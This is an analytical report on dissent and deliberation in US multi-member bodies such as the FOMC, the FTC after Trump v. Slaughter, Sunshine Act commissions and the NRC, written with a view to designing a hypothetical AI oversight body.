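Members who dissented had less influence afterwards. Each dissent in the previous four meetings weakened the link between a member's preference and the decision by 0.08, from a starting point of 0.42, or almost 20%. Over the four meetings, the influence lost from one dissent added up to about four-fifths of what a member normally had at a single meeting. The committee met ten or eleven times a year, so the loss was noticeable but not ruinous.

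### Penalty or prior disagreement

Howes and colleagues interpret the loss as punishment by the chair. They also offer another explanation, that members vote no when they realise they have lost the argument and that policy will keep moving away from them. In that case, their later preferences would match the decisions poorly even if nobody punished them.

The statistics don't settle this. When the researchers controlled for each member's usual behaviour and for how far the member had recently stood from the others, the loss per dissent fell from almost 20% to about 14%, and the evidence for it weakened. The alternative explanation also predicts that a member's preferences have less effect on the decision when the member holds unusual views, but the controls only allow decisions to be higher or lower on average in that case.

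A better test would compare dissenters with members who argued just as hard but voted yes. If both groups lost the same amount of influence, the dissenting vote itself would have added nothing to the loss. Howes and colleagues did not make this comparison.

They predict that dissents will become more frequent at the end of a chair's term, because a chair who is about to leave can't punish anyone for long. Jerome Powell's last meeting as chair, in April 2026, drew four dissents, the most since October 1992. But his successor, Warsh, faced three at his second meeting, when he had years to retaliate, so punishment by the chair can't fully explain how often members dissent.

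On either reading, members who dissent should not expect to win the committee over at the next few meetings, so the main benefit of a formal dissent has to come from its effect on outsiders.

### Dissents as a warning of drift

Outsiders can learn from a formal dissent that a body is moving away from its purpose, and roughly where to look. By April 2026, for example, inflation had been above the Fed's 2% target for five years, and an outsider might have wondered whether the committee still meant to reach it. In that month's vote, three Reserve Bank presidents objected to the passage in the statement that hinted at lower rates. A journalist or a member of Congress could then ask the chair to defend that passage, and ask again a year later.

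But most FOMC dissents are probably about economics rather than the mandate. Howes and colleagues found that members who usually wanted high rates and those who usually wanted low ones reacted much alike once they agreed that inflation was a problem. They differed mainly over how monetary policy works. Those who wanted lower rates expected a cut to create more jobs and less inflation than the other members did. A reader who treats every dissent as a warning about mission drift will therefore probably misread most of them.

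A warning is also more useful if it tends to be right. In March 2022 James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, voted to raise rates by half a point instead of a quarter, and by June the committee was raising them by three-quarters of a point at a time. The three presidents of April 2026 also look right so far. The rate was about 3.6% then, according to Daily Sabah's *US Fed holds rates steady again, signals possible cuts amid rare dissent*. By October it was higher, and consumer prices were up 3.7% on the year.

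Such examples are easy to find because dissenters often disagree with each other. At the April meeting governor Stephen Miran voted for an immediate cut, so somebody was likely to look right later. Who looks right can also change. When the committee lowered the rate to between 3.75% and 4% in October 2025, Miran wanted a larger cut and Kansas City president Jeff Schmid wanted none. Miran looked right in December, when the committee cut again. By October 2026 the rate was back between 3.75% and 4%, which makes Schmid's caution look better.

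A fair test would judge every dissent against later inflation and employment, which neither Howes and colleagues nor Tsang and Yang did. Tsang and Yang come closest. They found that hidden dissent was strongly correlated with an estimate of how far policy was from the best available. This suggests that members' doubts contain useful information. But the finding concerns what members said rather than how they voted, and it does not show that the doubters wanted to move policy in the right direction.

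### Too little dissent or too much

Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, often dissented and thinks the committee lost viewpoints it needed. In *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views*, Lacker (2024) counts 0.73 dissents per meeting under Ben Bernanke, 0.70 under Janet Yellen and 0.31 under Powell up to that point. Governors dissented 63 times in the 1980s and only twice between 1995 and early 2024. Nobody dissented between September 2020 and Bullard's vote in March 2022, while inflation rose sharply and outside economists argued fiercely about it.

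Lacker suggests two causes and calls both conjectures. The first is a change in how Reserve Bank presidents are selected. Reserve Banks used to choose a candidate and then ask the Board in Washington for approval. More recently the Board has vetted lists of prospects early and suggested names of its own. In 2009 just over half of the presidents had published several academic papers on monetary economics or macroeconomics, and no new president since 2011 has had that background. Lacker thinks people with that background are more willing to question the majority. The second cause is a change in what members feel free to say in public. After the financial crisis, critics in Congress could quote one Fed official against another, which made open disagreement awkward for the Board. He contrasts this with the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members feel they owe the public an account of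 their own views.

The decline in dissents could also mean that members kept disagreeing but stopped voting no. EconReporter's *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* (2026) argues this about the unanimous votes from July 2022 to September 2024, when officials at times disagreed more than they did at the divided meeting of April 2026. Lacker's case is stronger for 2021, because members' speeches and published forecasts also varied little that year. The 2021 transcripts, due in early 2027, should show whether anyone raised doubts at the meetings.

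Powell gave the opposing view in a 2016 speech that Lacker quotes. He accepted that people who dislike a policy should know that someone argued their side. But he thought policy works better when the public understands what the committee as a whole intends, and that many competing voices make that harder. In remarks quoted in William Blair's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026*, Governor Christopher Waller defends differing views as the point of having a committee, but warns that after a 7–5 vote, one member switching sides could change the direction of policy.

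That is a serious problem for a body whose decisions work by shaping expectations. It matters less for one that grants or refuses licences, because a licence approved by one vote is as valid as one approved unanimously, but a company that lost narrowly may still wait for a new member before trying again.

Members may also dissent to please an audience. Miran came to the Board from the White House and repeatedly voted for the lower rates that President Trump was demanding. He may have believed his own case, but outsiders can't tell from his votes whether he did.

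### The rise in dissents in 2025 and 2026

The long period of near-unanimity ended in the second half of 2025. Fed chair Warsh came in asking for what he called a "good family fight". According to figures in Burns (2026), *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*, by July 2026 he had met more opposition than any chair so early in the job since Paul Volcker in 1979.

| Meeting | Decision | Votes against | What the dissenters wanted |
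|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Cut | 2 | One a larger cut, one no cut |
| December 2025 | Cut | 3 | One a larger cut, two no cut |
| April 2026 | No change | 4 | One a cut, three no hint of future cuts |
| July 2026 | No change | 3 | A rise |
| October 2026 | No change | 2 | A rise |

The simplest explanation is that the decisions became harder. Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* cites a weakening job market and inflation that tariffs kept above target. Under the Fed's mandate, the first was a reason for lower rates and the second for higher ones, which fits the dissents in both directions in late 2025. By the summer of 2026 inflation was the bigger worry, and all the dissenters wanted higher rates.

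Politics is another possible explanation. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (January 2026) forecast a lasting rise from the very low dissent rates of the previous thirty years, with its size depending on Trump's choice of chair and on how politicised monetary policy became. The political explanation fits Miran's votes best. It could also explain some votes on the other side, if Reserve Bank presidents wanted to show they were resisting pressure.

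Neither explanation is enough if EconReporter is right that members disagreed more at times when every vote was unanimous. Members must also have become more willing to vote no, as they would under an outgoing chair with little time left to punish anyone and then a new one who invited argument. That would also fit Howes and colleagues' finding that the chair's identity predicts dissent better than the size of the disagreement does. If so, outsiders can learn as much about the chair as about the policy from a rise or fall in the number of dissents.

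### Members who can afford to object

Cook's dissent in October 2026 was her first since she joined the Board in 2022. She voted for higher rates while Trump, who had demanded lower ones, was trying to remove her. She could still vote because the Supreme Court had refused on 29 June to let him dismiss her while her case continues. According to Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter*, the justices cited the Federal Reserve's "unique historical tradition".

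On the same day the Court removed this protection from members of other commissions. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, and its founding law let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, which left two Republicans. The dismissal letters cited none of these grounds and called their service "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Court upheld the firings six to three and overruled almost everything that remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such officials.

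Mint notes that the 1935 decision had also helped keep other agencies independent, including the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump had already removed members of both boards and of the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's argument that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own" and must therefore answer to the president. On this view, a commissioner who resists an elected president is obstructing democratic control. This is a problem for anyone worried about mission drift, because Congress, not the president, wrote the agency's purpose into law. A commissioner may disagree with an administration's priorities precisely because she is holding to that purpose.

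The firings removed the people most likely to dissent. The FTC's founding law allows one party no more than three of the five seats, but a president can obey that limit and still leave the other seats empty. The members who stay also risk much more by objecting. An FOMC member who dissented in the 1970s or 1980s might have lost some influence for a few meetings. Slaughter lost about four years of her term, and although her dismissal letter mentioned no particular vote, her former colleagues could still conclude that dissenting would put their own seats at risk.

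Outsiders will also learn less from their silence. Suppose a commissioner privately disagrees with 20% of decisions. If she dissents from half of those, outsiders who see her vote yes can put the chance that she disagrees at 11%. If she is willing to dissent from only one in ten, the chance is 18%, so outsiders learn almost nothing from her yes vote.

Dissenters can be protected by who appoints them as well as by secure terms. Reserve Bank presidents, who cast most of the votes against recent FOMC decisions, are chosen by local directors rather than by the US president. Lacker's account of how the Board came to influence those appointments shows that this protection can weaken without any change in the law.

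The Court left Congress some room to protect members of a body that "exercises no part of the executive power" from removal. A purely advisory AI custodian might qualify. One that could license or penalise AI developers probably would not, unless the courts granted it an exception like the Federal Reserve's. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving such a body real powers and giving its members the job security to dissent.

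## How the Government in the Sunshine Act changed American commissions

The Government in the Sunshine Act, which took effect in March 1977, normally requires American commissions such as the FTC to let the public listen while commissioners deliberate. Everyone present can see who is speaking. This rule is more demanding than the practice at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, which publish members' words years after a meeting.

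Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida introduced the first version of the Act in 1972, and the bill eventually passed the Senate 94 to 0 and the House 390 to 5, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). By 1984 ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had concluded that commissioners were deliberating together less than before. The Act opened their meetings to the public, but they could still do much of their business without meeting.

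### What counts as a meeting

The Act applies to federal agencies headed by two or more members, most of whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The Administrative Conference of the United States put the number of these agencies at about 70 in 2014, but elsewhere it says about 50. The Act does not cover the Environmental Protection Agency because it has a single head.

The U.S. Code defines a meeting as deliberations that involve enough members to act for the agency (a quorum) and that "determine or result in the joint conduct or disposition of official agency business". In 1984 the Supreme Court held that members who gather only to receive information are not holding a meeting, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later based its own narrow definition on that ruling.

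The headcount affects small commissions most. The table assumes that all seats are full and that the quorum is a bare majority.

| Members | Quorum | Pairs who may talk privately | Groups of three who may talk privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 21 of 21 | 35 of 35 |

Any two members of a five-member commission can discuss a pending case informally, but if a third joins, they must stop or follow the Act's procedures. In a three-member commission, any discussion of the case between two members counts as a meeting, even by telephone.

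Vacancies can change how many members may talk privately. Suppose a five-member commission loses two members. If its quorum stays at three, any two of the remaining members can still talk privately. If its quorum is a majority of the members in office, it falls to two, and no members can discuss anything privately with each other. A president can therefore restrict how the remaining members talk to each other by leaving seats empty.

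### Closed meetings and their records

An agency can close a meeting, or part of one, on ten grounds. The first eight cover classified information, internal personnel rules, information that another law makes secret, trade secrets, accusations of crime or formal censure, personal privacy, law-enforcement investigations, and reports on the condition of banks. The ninth applies when early disclosure would cause financial speculation, endanger a financial institution, or frustrate a planned action. The tenth covers subpoenas, lawsuits, and formal decisions on particular cases.

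None of these exemptions protects candid discussion for its own sake. The Freedom of Information Act exempts internal memos and letters to protect the exchange of views before a decision, but Congress deliberately left an equivalent exemption out of the Sunshine Act. In 1989 a federal court ruled that the ninth exemption did not cover an advisory commission that had closed a meeting so its members could speak candidly.

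An agency can close a meeting only if a majority of its whole membership votes on the record to do so. Within a day, it must publish each member's vote, a full written explanation of the closure and a list of the people it expects to attend. Its chief lawyer must certify that the closure is legal. The agency normally announces each meeting, open or closed, at least a week ahead.

An agency must keep a full transcript or recording of a closed meeting. For meetings about bank supervision, financial markets, litigation or formal cases, it may keep minutes instead, but these must describe every view members expressed. It must release whatever the exemptions do not cover, and a transcript must identify each speaker. The Act does not require a transcript of an open meeting, presumably because the public could attend. It also requires no record of a private talk between two members of a five-member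 commission.

Anyone can sue over a violation, and the agency has to prove that it complied. But the usual remedy is an order to release the transcript or to obey the Act in the future. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, no court has reversed an agency's decision because members reached it in violation of the Act.

### Deciding without a meeting

Commissioners have three lawful ways to do business without triggering the Act. The most common is probably notational voting, in which they circulate papers and vote in writing. A federal appeals court approved this in a 1978 case about the Federal Communications Commission, reasoning that the Act governs meetings but does not require agencies to hold them. In 2018, another appeals court approved its use for a routine matter.

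Notational voting can leave a better record than a meeting if the agency publishes members' written reasons. But it also changes which law applies to the discussion. When a commissioner raises a doubt in a memo to her colleagues instead of in an open meeting, the agency can usually treat the memo as an internal document and may be able to withhold it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Members can also talk one to one, in series. On a five-member commission, the chair can assemble a majority in two conversations by persuading one colleague, who then persuades another. The other two members may hear nothing until the vote. It takes ten conversations for every member to hear every colleague's view directly, and if someone changes their mind in the last one, some members will have heard a view that person no longer holds. In a single meeting, everyone present would hear the change.

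Serial talks favour whoever holds most of them, usually the chair. A chair who has spoken to all four colleagues knows everyone's position, while each colleague may have heard only the chair's account of what the others think. Three members who would have been persuaded by an objection if they had heard it together may instead hear it separately, each time along with the chair's reply. Members excluded from the early conversations are in much the same position as the Reserve Bank president in the pre-meeting model.

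Some states have tried to prevent this. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Must a minimum number be present to constitute a "meeting"?* describes an Arkansas attorney general's opinion under which a series of two-member talks before a vote can count as an illegal attempt to avoid public discussion. But two members may meet alone if there is no sign of evasion. Enforcing such a rule therefore depends on finding out why officials talked, which is much harder than counting how many were present.

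The third route is to negotiate through staff. Only members count towards a quorum, so five commissioners' advisers can meet to negotiate a text that the commissioners themselves could not discuss privately. Each adviser then reports back and returns with instructions. This works reasonably well for bargaining over wording, but less well when a commissioner is still undecided, because an adviser can convey her position but can't be persuaded on her behalf.

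### The Administrative Conference's findings

In June 1984 David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas completed a study of the Act for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). ACUS adopted its conclusions that month in *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), which found that commissioners had become reluctant to discuss certain important matters and that their discussions might not help them to agree. In some agencies, commissioners had replaced group discussion with one-to-one talks, messages through staff, memos and notational voting. In 1989 Welborn, Lyons and Thomas published an article on the Act's effects on decision-making.

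The Administrative Conference of the United States called the loss of collegiality, meaning joint deliberation as well as courtesy, one of the Act's "clearest and most significant results". The usual argument for a commission over a single administrator is that members have to explain their reasoning to equals and answer opposing views. If they stop doing so together, the staff and the chair gain influence and the other members lose it.

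This shift could make mission drift easier. A commission's staggered terms usually prevent a single appointment from changing its direction, but they offer less protection if the chair controls what the other members hear. Stronger staff influence could instead limit drift if long-serving officials remember why the agency adopted a rule. ACUS did not test either possibility.

ACUS gave no figures in its recommendation and did not name the agencies that had changed. It acknowledged that nobody had devised an accepted way to measure the quality of decisions under the Act. Its conclusion is therefore about how members worked and does not show that they regulated any worse.

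A better count came thirty years later, when Bernard Bell, a law professor, surveyed 32 agencies for ACUS. Fourteen reported that they settled more than 75% of their matters by written, or notational, vote. This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about the Act because it describes what agencies do, but it counts every matter equally. An agency that decides 320 routine matters on paper and discusses its 80 most difficult ones in open meetings uses notational voting 80% of the time without avoiding any serious public debate. The survey also cannot show how much agencies relied on written votes before 1977.

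Reeve Bull drew on this survey in *Final Report on the Sunshine Act* (2014), which ACUS commissioned as it prepared new recommendations. Officials repeated many of the complaints ACUS had heard before. Several did not know whether members could legally hold preliminary discussions or "brainstorming" sessions. Even so, officials said they could generally do their work under the existing law.

ACUS's March 2014 draft, *Government in the Sunshine Act in the 21st Century*, put this more strongly, reporting that officials considered any amendment of the Act "unnecessary". ACUS removed that statement from the final version, so people who read only that version may overestimate how much officials wanted reform.

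ACUS also dropped a proposal that would have helped outsiders more. Its draft asked agencies to describe all the substantive business they did outside open meetings, including through a series of one-to-one talks. The final version covers only closed meetings and notational votes, asks for a brief summary of the conclusions, and specifically excuses agencies from describing what individual members said. Even this voluntary disclosure therefore omits serial talks, which leave the least evidence.

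### A commission that cannot easily discuss its own opinions

The Act is most restrictive at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to Occupational Safety and Health Administration citations for alleged safety violations. A judge at the commission hears the case, and the commission's three members can review the decision, much like an appeals court. Under the commission's rules, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in early 2026, deliberations between any two members can count as a meeting.

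Nearly all the commission's work consists of formal decisions on particular cases, so the Act's tenth exemption applies. The commission explains in the rules that OSHA publishes that it has closed almost all its meetings for this reason. Problems arise when members write the opinion, after they have met and voted.

At that stage, appeals court judges often change more than the wording. They may narrow a ruling to win a colleague's support, or discover a problem nobody had noticed. Some change their votes, and a draft dissent can become the majority opinion. A judge can do much of this by walking down the corridor to talk to a colleague.

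If two members of the Review Commission want to discuss one sentence in a draft, their conversation counts as a new meeting. They can use a simplified closing procedure that excuses them from the usual week's notice, but they still have to announce the discussion as soon as practicable and hold a recorded vote to close it. The general counsel has to certify that the closure is legal, and the commission must keep a recording, or minutes that describe each view. Few members would go through these steps to discuss a small change in wording, such as replacing "always" with "usually".

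In a Cato Institute article, a former deputy general counsel who assisted with the commission's deliberations before and after the Act writes that commissioners stopped calling or visiting each other about draft opinions and sent their staff lawyers to negotiate instead. He objects that the president chose the commissioners for their own training and experience, and that they, not their lawyers, are accountable for the result.

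His account is unusually direct evidence because he saw the same institution under both rules, but it is one insider's recollection, and he wants the law changed. The former commissioner and current employee he quotes agree with him, but they had the same reasons to dislike the procedure.

Members are discouraged from these discussions mainly by the work of holding them legally. The conformity effect does not seem to explain this case, because members would not be speaking to an audience of reporters and employers. The commission can keep the discussions closed, and under a 1986 court ruling an agency's need for confidentiality may outlast the legal case. A body can therefore displace deliberation without making it public, by attaching too much procedure to every exchange.

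This problem also has a narrower remedy than repealing the Act. The article quotes a study for ACUS, the study proposing that once an agency had properly closed a meeting about a case, members could discuss the case again without repeating the notice and closing procedures. Congress could adopt this without closing any meeting that the public can now attend. ACUS did not include the proposal in its 2014 recommendation.

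### The case for keeping the rule

However well or badly commissioners argue, the Act lets anyone find out a week ahead what a commission plans to discuss, attend its open meetings, and see which members voted to close the others. This matters most to people who have no lobbyist in Washington to call a commissioner's office and ask what is happening.

In 1984, members of the public complained to ACUS that agencies closed meetings on technical grounds without a substantial reason, that open discussions were sometimes too thin to follow, and that they could not get the documents members were discussing. They wanted agencies to apply the Act more generously. Some of these problems have simple solutions, such as publishing agendas and documents in advance, which ACUS recommended in 2014.

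Press organisations have opposed loosening the rule. In the 1990s, representatives of several told ACUS that they did not dispute members' reluctance to talk seriously in public, but they thought officials should change their behaviour. Government Technology's *Dodging the Sunshine* similarly argues that officials are doing the public's business, so the fault may lie with those who will not deliberate in public. If Congress relaxed the rule whenever officials found it uncomfortable, it would reward them for avoiding it.

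The prediction in this argument has not held up well. Congress also expected members to get used to open meetings eventually, but seven years later ACUS concluded that they had not. The argument about duty doesn't depend on that prediction, though. The evidence against it is also open to some doubt, because much of it comes from commissioners and their lawyers, who benefit personally from less scrutiny. An official who dislikes looking uninformed in public may sincerely describe that discomfort as a loss of collegiality.

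Better data would help, but Congress has largely stopped collecting it. The Act required agencies to report every year on their open and closed meetings. In 1988 GAO, Congress's auditor, sorted the information it wanted into 22 categories and found only one agency that covered them all. A later law ended many routine reports to Congress in May 2000, and a note to the Act in the U.S. Code lists this report among them. Academic interest has also been limited. ACUS (2014) counted 348 law review articles since 1995 that mentioned the Sunshine Act, compared with 7,032 that mentioned the Freedom of Information Act.

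The evidence is good enough to conclude that the Act moved some deliberation out of meetings. Bell's survey shows heavy use of written votes, and commissioners and journalists at several agencies independently describe negotiation through staff. The evidence is much weaker that decisions got worse, or that members would have argued more openly in closed meetings, where some might also have deferred to the chair.

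### What Congress has changed

The most careful proposal for reform came in 1995 from a committee that ACUS set up. The committee wanted Congress to let some agencies meet privately for a trial period of five to seven years. In return, the agencies would publish a detailed summary of each meeting within five days, stop using notational voting for important matters, and hold regular public meetings where members could discuss what they had said in private. The full Conference never voted on the proposal because ACUS itself closed temporarily soon afterwards.

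The best-known bills concerned the five-member FCC. A series of bills from Representative Anna Eshoo and others would have let three or more commissioners talk privately if they took no official action. Next TV's *Reps. Introduce Federal Communications Commission Collaboration Act* reported that each party would also have needed a member present. When a version of the bill returned in 2013, Commissioner Ajit Pai said it would help the FCC respond faster and meet its deadlines, according to Cablefax's *Congress Tries Again To Amend FCC Meeting Rules*.

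The bill's condition about parties was well designed. A commission with three members of one party and two of the other has ten possible groups of three. The bill would have let nine of them meet alone, but not the one made up entirely of the majority party, which is the only group of three that could decide everything on party lines without hearing an opponent.

The House more than once passed a wider FCC reform bill that included the private-meeting provision. Both parties had members who supported it, but they bargained over its terms. At one committee session, Eshoo tried to remove a one-year delay before the provision took effect. According to Next TV's *FCC Reform Bill Passes in Contentious Markup*, the committee's chairman, Greg Walden, replied that she had accepted the delay in exchange for Republicans dropping a cost-benefit requirement. None of these bills became law.

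Congress did change the rule for the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways. Until the end of 2015 it had three members, and no two could discuss pending business privately. In *STB*, a column for Railway Age, Wilner writes that one member, Deb Miller, had asked staff to work on new rules for meeting companies and other interested parties, but had "no idea" where her two colleagues stood. Miller found public sessions stiff, with members unwilling to challenge each other or admit they did not know something.

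Since December 2015, a majority of the Board's members have been able to meet privately if they take no vote or other official action, only members and employees attend, and the general counsel is present. The arrangement resembles the 1995 proposal but requires less of the agency in return.

| | 1995 proposal | Surface Transportation Board |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Trial of five to seven years | Permanent |
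| Public summary | Within five days, including the nature of the discussion | Usually within two business days, covering the matters discussed |
| Notational voting | Not for important matters | No new limit |
| Regular open meetings | Expected, where practicable | No new requirement |

If a private discussion bears directly on an open case, the Board publishes the summary only when it issues its final decision. Members can therefore change their minds before outsiders learn what they discussed.

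The summaries reveal little about members' reasoning. In March 2016 the three members met to discuss a planned arbitration scheme for disputes over rail rates. The general counsel's summary, *Meeting under Section 5, STB Reauthorization Act* (Keats, 2016), lists questions such as how to recruit enough qualified arbitrators and how to make arbitration more attractive, but it does not record any member's answer. When five members met with twenty staff in July 2022, Keats (2022) reported in one sentence that staff had briefed them on the Board's system for calculating rail costs. A briefing may not have involved much debate, so the shorter summary doesn't show that the Board had become more secretive. But someone checking these documents for mission drift could learn only which subjects members stopped discussing. The Bank of England's minutes also leave out names, but they summarise the arguments.

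The same law that changed the Board's rule on private discussion also enlarged the Board from three seats to five. Once those seats were filled, any two members could have talked privately even under the general rule. A simple comparison of the Board's decisions before and after the law, or with those of commissions that kept the old rule, would therefore mix the effects of the two changes and could not show whether private discussion improves decisions.

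Congress has given the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, a similar permission. For other agencies, the general definition of a meeting in U.S. Code's *Open meetings* is unchanged as of 2026, and the Review Commission's members still work under it. The exceptions are in separate laws about particular agencies, so the Cato Institute article is right that nobody has substantively amended the Act itself, but wrong to suggest that press opposition has blocked all reform.

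The Maritime Commission's rules add a safeguard like the one in the FCC bills. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonpublic Collaborative Discussions* requires at least one commissioner from each party to attend a private discussion, but only while the commission has members from more than one party. If a president removes every commissioner from the other party, the remaining members can meet privately without anyone from outside their party present.

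## Open records at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more in common with an AI custodian than any central bank does. Its five members license American civilian reactors and try to prevent accidents that will be very rare if they do the job well. They rely on the companies they regulate for much of their technical information, and they have to keep some of it secret. The Sunshine Act applies to them, and like many other commissions they decide much of their business by notational voting. But they usually publish their votes and reasons, so the NRC is a good test of whether written records can replace open debate.

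### What the Commission publishes

A decision usually begins with a numbered proposal from the staff, known as a SECY paper. Under the procedures in the NRC's *Voting* (2016), the secretary emails each commissioner a vote sheet, which the commissioner returns with a vote and any comments. Once a majority agrees, the secretary writes a memorandum with instructions for the staff. The NRC publishes a voting record with each commissioner's vote and views. The index in the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR)* goes back to 1997.

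In 2019, for example, the staff proposed a rule on how companies keep track of nuclear material. The commissioners voted over five weeks and explained their votes at varying length, RadWaste Monitor reported. Commissioner Jeff Baran raised three main objections, and the chairman and other members agreed with him. The secretary then told the staff to drop the rule and study what had gone wrong. An outsider could read who objected and why, and compare those reasons with the instructions to the staff.

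The NRC withholds papers on subjects including security, investigations, legal advice, formal cases and companies' proprietary information. According to the NRC's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2026* (2026), a number missing from the list means that the commissioners agreed to withhold that paper, so readers can still tell that it exists.

The vote sheets also show partial disagreement. An NRC member can accept some of the staff's recommendations and reject others, while an FOMC member has to vote for or against the whole package. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) on changes to reactor oversight, three of the five members marked both "approved" and "disapproved". The NRC released this record the day the decision became final, so outsiders could immediately see which members gave which reasons, instead of waiting five years for a transcript as they do with the FOMC.

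But a vote sheet is advocacy, in the sense Warsh used at the Bank of England. It records the position a member reached, but usually not the doubts that came before it or the colleague who settled them. Those five votes were dated from 24 September to 30 December 2025, and the record does not show what members said to each other in between.

Members confirm some written votes aloud at a public "affirmation session". At the session on 7 August 2026, held by telephone, the secretary read out three items and all five members said "aye" to each without debate, according to the transcript in the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026). Commissioner Matthew Marzano said afterwards that he could not support the third item, an order about the licensing of a uranium enrichment plant. Members were affirming votes they had already cast, so an "aye" did not necessarily mean support. A template in the NRC's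 *Voting* (2011) had the secretary name the dissenters, but the secretary named none in August.

After the roll call, Marzano objected that the Commission was getting ahead of Congress, which had set the framework for these cases and was still considering whether to change it. Unlike most FOMC dissents, this one concerned the limits of the regulator's mandate, which makes it much more useful to someone looking for mission drift.

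Staff can also disagree formally. An employee who is asked to sign off on a document can file a "non-concurrence", which explains the objection to the manager making the decision. An employee who objects to a position the agency has already taken can submit a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. These channels matter because engineers often know of a problem long before the commissioners do. The NRC does not publish these filings as routinely as it publishes commissioners' votes. An employee may prefer to keep an objection private, and some filings contain protected information.

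### The Three Mile Island transcripts

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had only very minor effects on health (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*), but for several days nobody could be sure of that. The commissioners held closed emergency meetings in Washington, while many of their experts worked at an operations centre in Maryland. The agency recorded the meetings, as the Sunshine Act required, and released transcripts within weeks.

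The transcripts showed that the commissioners knew very little. On 30 March, the chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and Pennsylvania's governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". That morning a helicopter had measured radiation of 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the plant. By coincidence, the staff in Maryland had just calculated that a hypothetical release would expose people on the ground to the same level. They took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. Hendrie had to advise the governor before anyone had cleared up the mistake. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

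Over the weekend, the staff feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, but this fear also rested on a technical error. A regulator that published only its decisions could have presented the episode as prudent caution. The transcripts let outsiders see that the commissioners had reasoned from bad information, which calls for a different remedy from bad judgement.

A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident and reported in October 1979. It criticised the communication between the plant, the staff and the commissioners, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer who led a separate inquiry for the NRC, made the same recommendation in January 1980. President Carter kept the five-member commission but gave its emergency powers to the chairman. This reform, which followed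 the disclosure of the commissioners' deliberations, left them less to deliberate about in an emergency. The contents list of the procedures that the NRC (2026) adopted in August still includes emergency response among the chairman's duties.

The commissioners spoke bluntly even though the law required a recording. They may have been too busy to think about later readers, or may not have expected publication so soon. The transcripts give little support to the idea that recording always makes discussion bland, but they cover a single emergency, when members had urgent questions to answer and no time to prepare speeches. Nobody has measured whether later commissioners, who had seen Hendrie's remarks in the newspapers, became more guarded.

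The transcripts were much less useful for explaining why the accident happened. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also misread what the reactor was doing. The Kemeny commission found that engineers' warnings about this incident never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had pressed concerns about Davis-Besse for months and took them to two commissioners days before the accident. A full record of the commissioners' earlier meetings would have contained little about the problem, because the people who understood it were still trying to reach the commissioners.

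### Private discussions among commissioners

After 1977, the NRC treated almost any discussion of business among three commissioners as a meeting under the Sunshine Act. A 1984 Supreme Court ruling allowed a narrower reading, and in 1985 the NRC copied the Court's definition into its rules. Under that definition, a discussion is a meeting only if it is focused enough on particular proposals or issues that members are likely to form "reasonably firm positions" on them. All five members can therefore talk privately about general or preliminary matters without giving notice or keeping a transcript.

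The NRC then left the rule unused for fourteen years. In February 1999 the commissioners accepted a proposal from two of them, Edward McGaffigan and Jeffrey Merrifield, to begin using it (Vietti-Cook, *Sunshine Act Practices*, 1999). The NRC's *Commission Moves to Revise Rules Governing Private Versus Public Meetings* (1999) gave efficiency and collegiality as the reasons. Its examples included technical briefings, "big picture" discussions and exploratory talks to generate ideas.

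In a notice that May, the NRC argued that such discussions can be an important part of a commission's work, and that its own overly strict reading of the law had prevented them since 1977. While revising the notice, the commissioners also pointed to the practice of two other agencies (NRC, 1999). One was the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, but its members had become so wary of the Act that they negotiated draft opinions through their lawyers. A permissive definition does not help much if nearly all of an agency's work consists of specific cases, since any useful conversation will concern a particular proposal.

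Representative Edward Markey, the Natural Resources Defense Council (an environmental group) and the consumer group Public Citizen sent the most detailed criticism. An NRC staff paper (1999) lists the critics' arguments, including that the rule would not stop commissioners from holding off-the-record discussions with the industry. The NRC's lawyers thought they could dispose of the legal objections fairly quickly. The agency promised to hold no private discussions during the comment period, and then decided to go ahead with the rule.

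The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that the NRC's definition conflicted with the Act. In July 2000 a federal appeals court ruled against the group in an opinion by Judge Merrick Garland. The court found that the definition neither conflicted with the Act nor undermined it, according to ELR's summary, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. NRC* (2000). The News Media & The Law (2000), a press-freedom magazine, stressed the group's complaint that the public had an obvious interest in discussions of nuclear safety. The court decided only whether the definition was lawful, not whether private discussion would make the NRC a better regulator.

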